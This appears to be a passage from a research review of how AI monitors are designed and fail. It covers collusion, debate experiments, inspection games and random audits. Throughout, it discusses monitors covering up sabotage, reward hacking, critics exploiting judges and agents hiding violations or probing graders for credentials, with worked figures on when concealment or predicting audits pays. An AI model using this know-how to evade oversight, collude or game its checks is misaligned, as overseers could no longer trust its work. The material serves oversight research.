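A common precaution is to have a fresh instance of the model do the review. It hasn't spent hours on the work and has no earlier statements to defend, but it has the same weights, so it starts with the same preferences and blind spots. Two cases from earlier sections suggest that a fresh start is not enough. The graders that Goel and colleagues tested had no part in producing the answers, yet they gave higher marks to models that resembled them. METR's reviewers were separate instances from the agents whose transcripts they read, but they still took on the agents' point of view. Neither case compares a fresh instance with one that did the work, so neither shows how much of the bias a fresh start removes.

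A principal can often tell the three causes apart by changing one thing at a time and running the review again:

| What the principal changes | If the monitor couldn't see the problem | If it favours familiar work | If it is covering up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a more capable monitor, or allows more time | it catches more | little changes | little changes |
| Rewrites the work in another style and removes signs of who wrote it | little changes | it becomes stricter | it becomes stricter if it protects a particular system |
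| Convinces the monitor that someone will check its verdict | it may read more carefully | little changes | it starts to flag |

These are expectations, not measured results, and the last row works only if the monitor believes what it is told. If the principal can read the monitor's reasoning, that may show whether the monitor missed the sabotage or knowingly approved it, since a monitor that describes the sabotage before approving it must have noticed it.

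Each cause calls for a different response. A better model helps with oversights and a different model helps with favouritism, but neither reliably prevents deliberate cover-ups. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a developer would do after catching an AI cheating. Rivera and colleagues now offer a partial answer for monitors. They trained models to cover up several kinds of misconduct, and found that correcting one kind of cover-up removed most, but not all, of the others. Collusion that arose without such training might be easier or harder to remove.

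### Borrowing from cartel law

Competition authorities have long experience breaking up conspiracies among parties who profit from silence. Idowu and colleagues review the authorities' methods and ask which would carry over to AI. They mostly offer proposals, and much of the experimental support comes from simulated markets rather than from monitors.

The best-supported proposal for reducing collusion is to use varied systems. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Keppo and colleagues that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when their algorithms were more varied, which fits Drexler's list. For monitors, this means buying some from other developers, although models from different companies still share many mistakes, and nobody knows how far they share motives.

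Rotation is more doubtful. Public agencies rotate their inspectors because long contact with an industry can lead them to adopt its outlook. METR's reviewers adopted an agent's outlook while reading a single transcript, so moving them on after a month would have been far too late. Replacing a monitor with another instance of the same model changes very little. Choosing at random among different models for each case could help, because an agent couldn't predict which one would read its work. Preventing monitors from carrying notes about an agent from one case to the next would also help.

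Rewards for reporting have the strongest record among people. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for running a cartel, but MAN, which had revealed it, escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion. Only the first member to confess gets full immunity, so each has to worry that another will confess first.

Suppose that a conspiracy is worth V in total and its n members share the gains equally. If the first member to report receives B, then, ignoring the risk of discovery, each member does better by staying silent only while V/n is greater than B. With V = 100, a reward of 6 is enough to break up a ring of twenty, in which each member's share is 5, but too small to break up a pair, whose members get 50 each. This is Drexler's point about numbers again, but the calculation assumes that the gains are divided, as money has to be. An outcome that all the systems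 want, such as an escape from human control, is worth its full value to each of them however many take part.

Monitors that report other systems also need protection, because an accused system can retaliate with a low rating if AI systems rate one another's work. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. Under this rule, the first program to undercut a cartel receives a guaranteed income if the others cut their prices to punish it. The guarantee makes punishment pointless, so in theory nobody has to pay it. A developer could do something similar by discarding any rating that a system gives to a monitor that has reported it.

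The risks of rewarding findings apply here too. Agents may file false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward. A report can take a lot of work to check if it rests on a model's own account of its internal state rather than on a log or a failed test. Idowu and colleagues conclude that the reward has to be large enough to break up a conspiracy but not so large that reporting becomes the most profitable thing a system can do.

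A race to confess also depends on the members knowing that they belong to a conspiracy. Truck makers that meet to fix prices know this, but two copies of a model that are lenient towards each other because of how they were trained may have no representation of an arrangement to confess. To detect this kind of leniency, the principal is better off planting known problems and counting how many go unreported, because that works whether or not the monitor represents an arrangement.

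## Does opposition help a judge reach the right verdict?

Even if two opposed models never collude, their opposition is useful only if it helps the judge decide between them. Irving and colleagues left it to future experiments to determine whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since tested this by counting how often judges pick the right answer.

### Alone, with one adviser, or with two

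In the usual experiment, a judge chooses between two possible answers to a question, one of them right. In the baseline condition, the judge answers alone. In the second condition, called consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters normally assign the model's answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half of the time, and the judge can't tell when. In the third condition, two models debate, each defending a different answer.

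A judge who always believes such an adviser scores 50%, the same as guessing, so beating the single adviser is a fairly weak test. Beating the judge working alone is a better one, because a principal has no reason to pay for the models if the judge does just as well without them.

The case of a judge with a single adviser is still worth studying because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in that judge's position. People in that position are easy to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models persuaded unsure people equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Such people were scarce, because participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least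 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

### Stories the judge could not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the best-known positive result. The judge answered questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 7,000 tokens long, that only the debaters could read. Each debate had three rounds and a transcript limit of 900 words. The debaters could quote the story, and a simple program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The strongest debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which is long outdated, and wrote sixteen versions of each argument, from which a model picked the most persuasive.

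| Judge | Alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the model judges lost by not seeing the text.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. But more persuasive single advisers made the judge less accurate. This is a strong argument against rewarding a single adviser for the judge's approval, since in this setting the adviser improved most at defending wrong answers.

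Much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. Model judges did worse when the researchers took away the quotation tool and left only arguments, and they did better with quotations alone than with both. On balance, free argument helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. This fits Irving and colleagues' condition that debate needs some facts neither side can fake.

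The causes of the human judges' mistakes also differed between conditions. In debates, the most common cause was that the honest side made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. With a single adviser, it was that the judge failed to draw out the important passages when the adviser was defending the wrong answer and had no reason to volunteer them. People who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as people who only read the transcript.

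### The same information on both sides

Debaters can obviously help a judge who hasn't seen the story. Supervisors of advanced AI may instead see all the evidence but be unable to follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the text that the questions were about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

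Debate beat the randomly assigned adviser on every type of task. Compared with the judge working alone, the results were much less impressive:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
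| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, giving the judge the text worked better than any debate, even for the weakest judge. A principal who can show the judge the monitored system's logs should therefore do that before arranging a debate about them.

The judges' limits explain some of the failures. The researchers read twelve debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge chose wrongly. In eleven, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

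### An adviser that chooses its own answer

Outside experiments, models aren't randomly assigned wrong answers to defend, so Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and 84% of the other text questions.

Judges facing a lone adviser were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. If q is the share of questions on which the model chooses correctly, and debate costs the judge a points of accuracy on those while gaining b points on the rest, overall accuracy rises only when

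(1 − q)·b > q·a

At q = 0.88, debate improves overall accuracy only if the gain is more than about seven times the loss. The gain was smaller than that on the hidden-text questions, so judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser. If a monitored system behaves well in 98% of cases, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. A principal may still prefer debate, because accepting sabotage can be far worse than rejecting good work, and overall accuracy counts both errors equally.

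### Judges who start with a belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and gave them no privileged information. The questions were about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

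Among human judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is encouraging, but less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The people who read debates happened to start well below the 50% expected by chance, so some of their improvement may be a drift back towards it, and they finished less than eight points above it. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with fewer than a hundred people in each, that gap could easily be luck.

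AI judges with no implanted belief gave mixed results:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically clear. Gemma, the smallest of these judges, was mostly right at first but did about as well as guessing after reading three rounds of argument.

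Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain from debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to start from a false belief, debate reinforced the belief and lowered the model's accuracy from 13% to 8%. With the same instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%.

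Adding judges helped people but not panels made up of copies of one model. When people voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49% to 44% accuracy as they deliberated. Copies holding the minority view tended to give way, somewhat more often when they were right. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models became more accurate after deliberating, but Carro and colleagues also gave those judges different personas and can't say which difference mattered.

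### What the critic has to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes a more exact condition for when opposition helps, based on programming and abstract reasoning tasks. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's position as a claim to verify. A judge that only summarises what the critic said gains nothing from the critic's skill. The first requirement rules out a common arrangement in which a developer uses the same model as critic and judge. The second may explain why some judges did badly in other experiments.

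In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a minimum level of capability that a judge needs for debate to help. The pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5, a judge only slightly weaker than the debaters. In the situation that motivates debate, the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

Elasky and Nakasako also report mostly negative results from debates in which the participants put forward their own answers. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge the proposed answers without arguments did at least as well as either. Unlike in the earlier experiments, where one debater always held the right answer, both could be wrong, and judges then tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. A judge could likewise endorse a monitor's mistaken objection to work whose real fault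 lies elsewhere.

### Training the debaters

In all of these experiments the researchers only prompted the models, whereas Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. In an early test of this in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and found that judges became more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a more demanding test. It builds on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a common training method in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. This method risks reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its work gets worse. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite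 as a fixed judge.

1. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution.
2. Another copy, Bob, reads it and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

In the comparison runs, which left out Bob, the judge's verdicts gradually became less reliable, and accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answer key.

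The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues reasonably care more about the stability. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so doesn't know when to stop training. Reward hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge, but letting Alice reply to the critique made up for this.

The result depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, they grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit its judge unless something restrains it. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year improved the accuracy of solutions, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

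When unrestrained, the critic attacked too much, even though Alice and Bob shared the same weights and might have been expected to show the leniency between copies described in the previous section. This is mild evidence that training on opposed rewards can overcome any sympathy copies have for each other, at least while the training lasts and the models have nothing larger to gain from cooperating.

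### Looking for sabotaged research

A test published in November 2026 is closer to what a monitor does than mathematics and story questions are. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of AI safety research codebases, some genuine and some subtly sabotaged. The judge has to say how suspicious each one is.

The judge's score was its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so no one has to choose a threshold for flagging.

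Debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge. Yudelson and colleagues got better results by splitting the inquiry among many parallel agents, each looking for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage. This scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge, which means ranking roughly nine more pairs in every hundred correctly. They describe the difference as within noise, and the work is ongoing.

If the advantage of splitting the work holds up, one explanation is that the hard part is finding the sabotage. Two debaters reading the same codebase can argue about whether it looks suspicious without either having noticed the altered line. An agent that checks only whether the training and test data overlap is more likely to notice an overlap. The judge can also see the code, so the debaters have no hidden facts to reveal.

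### Winning an argument and finding a fault

Debaters who argue over two fixed answers have to do little searching for faults, because the experimenters have already written the right answer and assigned it to one side, which only has to argue for it. A monitor starts with work that may have no faults, and it has to find one before it can persuade anyone of it. Debate experiments with assigned answers therefore provide a good deal of evidence about settling disputes, but very little about whether rewarding a monitor for finding faults makes it look harder.

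Bob's reward also gives him more reason to attack correct work than a reward for confirmed faults would. Suppose Alice's solution is correct, and an attack on it has a chance s of winning each of the judge's votes. Attacking earns Bob s on average, and admitting that the solution is right earns him next to nothing, so he does better by attacking whenever s is above zero. Now suppose a monitor earns g for a confirmed fault and loses f for a rejected one, and the check wrongly confirms a false objection with probability e. By the flagging threshold from the first section, with e in place of p and no penalty for misses, attacking correct work is worthwhile only when e is above f / (f + g). If g and f are equal, the check would have to confirm more than half of false objections. If the check consists of rerunning a failing test, e should be close to zero however well the monitor argues.

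In a debate, a critic that finds a real error but can't explain it to a weak judge gets little reward, while a monitor that submits an input on which the program fails can be rewarded without explaining the error. Kenton and colleagues tried using the answer key to train a critic to convince the judge. The critic improved slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were so erratic and hard to change that good critiques didn't reliably change them.

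## Does paying for catches make the monitored system behave better?

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, every vote the critic won directly reduced the solver's reward. Rewarding a monitor for catches affects the monitored system less directly. If a principal doubles the monitor's reward for a catch, the monitored system's reward stays the same, and its behaviour changes only if the monitor checks more and the system responds. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and Agarwal and colleagues apply it to two AI models that learn together.

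### The inspection game

The monitored system behaves well with probability p_align. The monitor checks a case with probability p_audit by sending it for a full examination, which always establishes the truth. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

The monitored system earns r_A when it behaves well or when nobody checks, and a lower amount, r_M, when a check exposes misconduct. Misbehaving also brings it an extra gain Ω, such as the approval that a plausible wrong answer can win. So misconduct gains Ω for certain and loses r_A − r_M if a check follows. Good behaviour pays better when

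p_audit·(r_A − r_M) > Ω

The monitor earns r_catch when a check finds misconduct, loses r_fp when it finds none, and pays r_audit for the check either way. These correspond to the catch reward g, the false-alarm penalty f and the search cost c of earlier sections. The expected gain from a check is

(1 − p_align)·r_catch − p_align·r_fp − r_audit = r_catch − r_audit − p_align·(r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose that Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and that r_catch is larger than r_audit. If the monitor always checks, the monitored system does best to behave. Checks then lose money, so the monitor does best to stop, and once it stops, misconduct pays again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides mix their choices, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

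p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Each side's behaviour depends only on the *other* side's payoffs. The monitor's reward determines how well the monitored system behaves:

| r_catch | r_audit | r_fp | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |

On these assumptions, rewarding catches improves behaviour, but with sharply diminishing returns. Reaching 99% with the costs in the first row takes a catch reward of about 60. Fining false alarms makes behaviour worse, because a monitor that risks a larger fine won't check until misconduct is more common.

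For the decision to flag, a plain accuracy reward is equivalent to r_catch = r_fp = 1, which gives only 45% good behaviour here. Penalising misses helps because the penalty adds to r_catch in both places in the formula. A miss penalty of 2 raises good behaviour to about 73%.

However, the model understates the case for fining monitors for false alarms. It assumes their checks are always right, so a fine can't make them more careful. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* analyses a similar choice for police. It finds that stronger penalties for wrongful arrest can reduce mistaken arrests but increase crime, while penalties that are too weak lower the quality of investigations, which also increases crime. A monitor that guesses is a poor deterrent, because the monitored system gains little by behaving well if it is almost as likely to be flagged either way.

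### Why harsher penalties can fail

Penalising the monitored system more heavily, the obvious alternative, can leave its behaviour unchanged while more misconduct goes unnoticed. With Ω = 0.5, r_A − r_M = 2 and the payoffs in the first row of the table, the monitor checks 25% of cases. Doubling the penalty gap to 4 halves the checking rate to 12.5% and leaves good behaviour at 60%, so the share of all cases that contain unnoticed misconduct rises from 30% to 35%.

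The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). He compared a driver deciding whether to speed with a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. People's decisions don't affect the chance of rain, but police patrol less when nobody speeds. Tsebelis gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather, as if one were alone on an island.

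Tsebelis argued that a higher fine may well reduce speeding at first, but the police then notice and relax enforcement, and speeding returns to its old level. Rewarding drivers for obeying the law fails for the same reason. Managers and regulators can still use larger rewards and penalties so that they can monitor less. But to reduce misconduct, he advised, they have to change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

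His evidence was indirect. Studies disagreed about whether heavier penalties reduced crime, which is compatible with his theory but also with a real effect that is hard to measure. Later experiments tested the game more directly. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the prediction that each player's incentives affect only the other's behaviour a "strategic incentive effect". According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments show that higher punishments reduce inspection, as predicted, but that offenders also respond to them more than the equilibrium predicts. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that penalties on the monitored system are useless.

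*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects on theoretical grounds, calling Tsebelis's conclusion misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent, and cites tax evasion in particular. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, for example, the enforcer keeps the fine, so a larger fine also raises r_catch, and offences fall. An AI developer sets the penalty and r_catch separately, so it would have to link them deliberately.

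The paradox also disappears if the monitor can't choose how often to check. In the example, if ordinary software sent 26% of cases for examination, the monitored system would always do better by behaving well. A monitor rewarded for catches would never choose to keep to that rate, because each check on a well-behaved system would lower its payoff by 0.6.

### An inspector that moves first

Tsebelis thought it made no difference whether the police chose their patrol rate first. He reasoned that any rate above the equilibrium would stop all speeding, and the police would then cut back. This assumes that the police consider only the immediate return. Andreozzi (2008), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, instead considers one policeman who stays in the job and faces a large population of short-sighted potential offenders. He finds that a forward-looking policeman may tolerate more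 offences than a short-sighted one.

Andreozzi found in 2004 that rewarding inspectors more for enforcement can increase offences. This assumes that the inspector commits to a checking rate and the people being inspected respond to it. The inspector can then choose how much misconduct there will be, and may prefer to have some left to catch.

Agarwal and colleagues' payoffs can show how this might happen, with a penalty of 1 added for each miss. As before, the monitored system misbehaves whenever the checking rate is below 25%. The monitor has two sensible options, a rate just above that and a rate just below it:

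| Reward for a catch | Monitor's payoff just above 25% (no misconduct) | Monitor's payoff just below 25% (constant misconduct) | Better for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.53 | preventing misconduct |
| 4 | −0.15 | 0.23 | allowing it |

Quadrupling the reward for catches reduces the monitored system's rate of good behaviour from 100% to zero. If neither side moved first, the same change would raise it from 76% to 89%. In this setting, rewarding catches and penalising misses also have opposite effects on behaviour, although they are interchangeable in the flagging threshold. Raising the miss penalty to 2 makes prevention the better choice for the monitor again, even with a catch reward of 4.

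A monitor that learns from a fixed set of transcripts can't get more catches later by checking less now, because its checking rate doesn't affect the misconduct it will see. The risk is greater when a monitor collects reward over a long period of training alongside the system it watches. Even then, it would have to learn this delayed effect, which is harder to learn than the value of a single catch.

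### Why training may never settle

A monitor paid by the catch loses its income when the system it checks behaves well, whether the monitor is an AI model or one of the audit firms in Bova and his co-authors' simulations. With the payoffs in the first row of the earlier table, a check breaks even when 60% of cases are sound and loses 0.3 on average when 80% are.

Training may not settle at 60% either. At the equilibrium, each side gets the same average reward whatever it does, so neither has a reason to keep to its own rate. Suppose good behaviour drifts up to 80%. Checking now lowers the monitor's average reward, so training makes it check less, and the checking rate falls below 25%. Misconduct then brings a higher average reward than good behaviour, so good behaviour falls, perhaps to 40%. A check now gains 0.3 on average, so the monitor checks more, behaviour improves, and the cycle restarts.

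Agarwal and colleagues note that learning doesn't necessarily lead to the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor. A developer that stops training at an arbitrary moment could therefore end up with a vigilant monitor and a well-behaved system, or with a careless monitor and a system that is getting worse.

A few changes to the game do produce a steady outcome. If the monitored system gains nothing from misconduct (Ω = 0), it can behave well with no checks at all. If the principal pays the monitor at least the cost of each check that finds nothing, and the penalty for misconduct exceeds the gain, the monitor always checks and the system always behaves. However, the principal then has to pay for a great many checks that find nothing.

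Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose the monitored system always tries to do well but still gets 5% of cases wrong, and the monitor earns r_catch for finding those errors too. With r_fp = 0.5 and r_audit = 0.1, a check remains worthwhile when

0.05·r_catch > 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1

or when r_catch is above 11.5. At that price, the monitor never runs out of things to catch, and with a large enough penalty on misconduct the monitored system has a lasting reason to behave. This may be part of what kept Medicare's auditing firms in business.

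The monitor is also rewarded for complaints that are wrongly upheld. If the monitored system makes no errors but the examiner wrongly upholds 5% of complaints against it, the monitor receives the same reward as if that 5% had been correct. The principal would see a steady supply of confirmed findings and might conclude that the monitor was still needed.

### Two coding models trained together

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid the instability by using adaptive rewards. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model that is very small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. The first copy, the solver, received a programming problem and either wrote a solution or declined. The second, the auditor, read the solution and either declined or wrote a single test that a correct program would pass and this one would fail. The researchers checked the solution against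 the benchmark's own tests. The only misconduct in this experiment was therefore submitting a wrong program instead of declining.

A separate procedure, the controller, changed the rewards during training:

1. The controller chose one of eight reward tables. Some were harsher on missed bugs, for example, and others on false alarms.
2. The solver trained under that table for 75 steps, and then the auditor did.
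3. The researchers scored the pair on problems outside the training set. A correct, unflagged program counted 1, a caught bug 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1.
4. The controller used the score to update its estimate of the table and chose again, favouring tables that had done well while still trying those it knew little about.

After 80 rounds, the results on 200 new problems were:

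| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default table | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right-or-wrong table | 60.8% |
| Solver alone, no auditor | 62.2% |

The right-or-wrong table gave the auditor a reward of 1 for a test that exposed a bug and 1 for a test that a correct program passed, which is close to rewarding accuracy. The auditor stayed active, but the solver hardly changed. The solver got no reward for a wrong program whether or not the auditor caught it, so the catches could not deter it from writing wrong programs, and the run is not evidence that accurate monitors fail to improve behaviour.

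Under the default payoff table, the solver did have a reason to avoid being caught, since it lost 1 for a bug that the auditor caught and earned 0.1 for one that the auditor missed, the same as for declining. If the auditor had caught half of the wrong programs, the solver would have done better to decline whenever it had less than about a 38% chance of being right. With no checks, it never did better by declining. After 46 rounds, the auditor had almost stopped checking, declining to write a test 99.7% of the time.

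Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, arguing that the auditor had too little incentive to keep looking as correct programs became common. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because around 60% of the solver's responses to new problems were still wrong at the end. The default table also favored silence. The auditor lost nothing for declining to test a faulty program, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a test that didn't work. A 7B model that often wrote bad tests could have learned to keep quiet however many bugs there were.

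The solver trained with adaptive rewards improved mainly by learning when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, 58% of its answers were wrong, not much below the 61.9% it started with. It chose which problems to decline fairly well, since 86% of its forced answers to those problems were wrong. This is a real improvement in behaviour, but declining is easy to overdo. A solver trained without an auditor, and with a reward of 0.1 for declining, declined 97.5% of the time.

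On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong answers to 57% of problems, compared with 84% for the solver trained on right-or-wrong rewards. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems, and it did worse than the original model under the principal's scoring.

Each training method had only one full run, so luck could account for some of the difference. It is also unclear what the controller learned. By the end, its estimates for the eight tables ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28, and the default table, which had failed when used throughout, ranked third. Perhaps switching tables, rather than finding a better one, kept the auditor from falling silent. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers were generally better, but the auditor's contribution peaked after about a quarter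 of the rounds, so better monitoring doesn't seem to have been the main source of the later gains.

### When the monitored system can hide what it did

A more direct way to keep checks going is to have some that don't depend on the monitor. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every case the monitor flags, plus a random share ρ of the cases it passes. The random cases are chosen after both models have acted, and neither model can see the choice. Even if the monitor never flags anything, the judge then reviews any misconduct with probability ρ. If the judge is reliable, a penalty gap above Ω/ρ is enough to deter misconduct. For example, if Ω is 0.5 and the judge reviews 5% of passed cases, the gap has to exceed 10.

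This once again lets a heavier penalty make up for rarer checks, as in ordinary deterrence, but it assumes that the review will find the evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) drops that assumption. In its economic model, an AI agent chooses whether to do something unauthorised and how much effort to put into hiding it, for instance by rewriting its command history.

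The paper's main result is that stronger auditing deters some misconduct and leads agents to hide the rest better. Suppose an agent gains 1 from a violation and loses 5 if an audit exposes the violation. An audit finds the evidence 80% of the time if the agent acts openly, but only 20% of the time if the agent gives up 0.3 to conceal the violation.

| Audit rate | Payoff from an open violation | Payoff from a hidden one | The agent's choice | Chance that an audit exposes it |
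|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.65 | open violation | 4% |
| 15% | 0.40 | 0.55 | hidden violation | 3% |

Tripling the audits has lowered the catch rate but still done some good, because an agent that stood to gain only 0.25 would break the rules at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one. A principal couldn't tell deterrence from concealment by counting catches, since both make catches rarer. A monitor rewarded per catch would lose just as much from either one.

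To deter the first agent completely, the principal would have to audit at least 70% of cases, or raise the penalty. With a penalty of 350, auditing 1% is enough. Employers can't usually threaten people with losses on that scale, but a developer writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

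- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether an audit is coming.
- The penalty can grow well beyond the loss of the reward for the task.

If the agent in the example could erase *all* the evidence by giving up 0.3, cheating would net it 0.7 at any audit rate and any penalty. The principal would then have to protect the records, make the agent give up more to conceal its cheating, or reduce what it gains by cheating. One way to reduce that gain is to reward the agent for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task. If the report earns 0.7, the agent has nothing to gain by cheating, because collecting 1 and giving up 0.3 for concealment also nets 0.7.

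The second condition matters most when audits are rare and penalties severe. Suppose the agent can pay 0.4 to learn whether an audit will take place, and breaks the rules only when it won't. If the audit rate is a, the agent's expected gain is 1 − a − 0.4, which is positive unless the principal audits at least 60% of cases. Raising the penalty doesn't change that threshold, because the agent never breaks the rules when it will be audited.

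Gans and Holden use these conditions to diagnose the Hugging Face attack. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer string, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing credit for that task. An agent that stopped honestly would also get no credit, so cheating could not leave it worse off. Agents that believed they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. OpenAI had also fixed the grading method in advance, so the agents could benefit from discovering it, and they searched for credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked. The evidence of the main violation survived their attempts to alter it. By this account, the penalty was too small and the grading too predictable, and OpenAI controlled both.

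The diagnosis fits the facts well, but it treats the agents as if they weighed expected gains and losses. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an AI agent ranks its options. A penalty can change a model in training only after an audit has caught something, so if audits are very rare, the model may almost never receive the penalty meant to deter it. Training a system against its monitor can also teach it to hide misconduct rather than stop misbehaving.

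Partial improvements in monitoring may do little to improve behavior, for similar reasons. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to watch a firm, which can redesign its conduct in response. If the regulator invests only partly in monitoring, it may get a backlog of cases and little deterrence. If the firm can also use AI to redesign its conduct more cheaply, the regulator needs still more monitoring to deter it.

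## What monitors learn when they are trained to find problems

The inspection game assumes that a monitor always finds the truth when it checks a case. A model has to learn to do this in training, and it may instead learn something easier that earns just as much reward. It can learn to complain at length, guess the usual verdict or sound confident, because training reinforces whichever habit raises the reward.

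### CriticGPT and the long list of complaints

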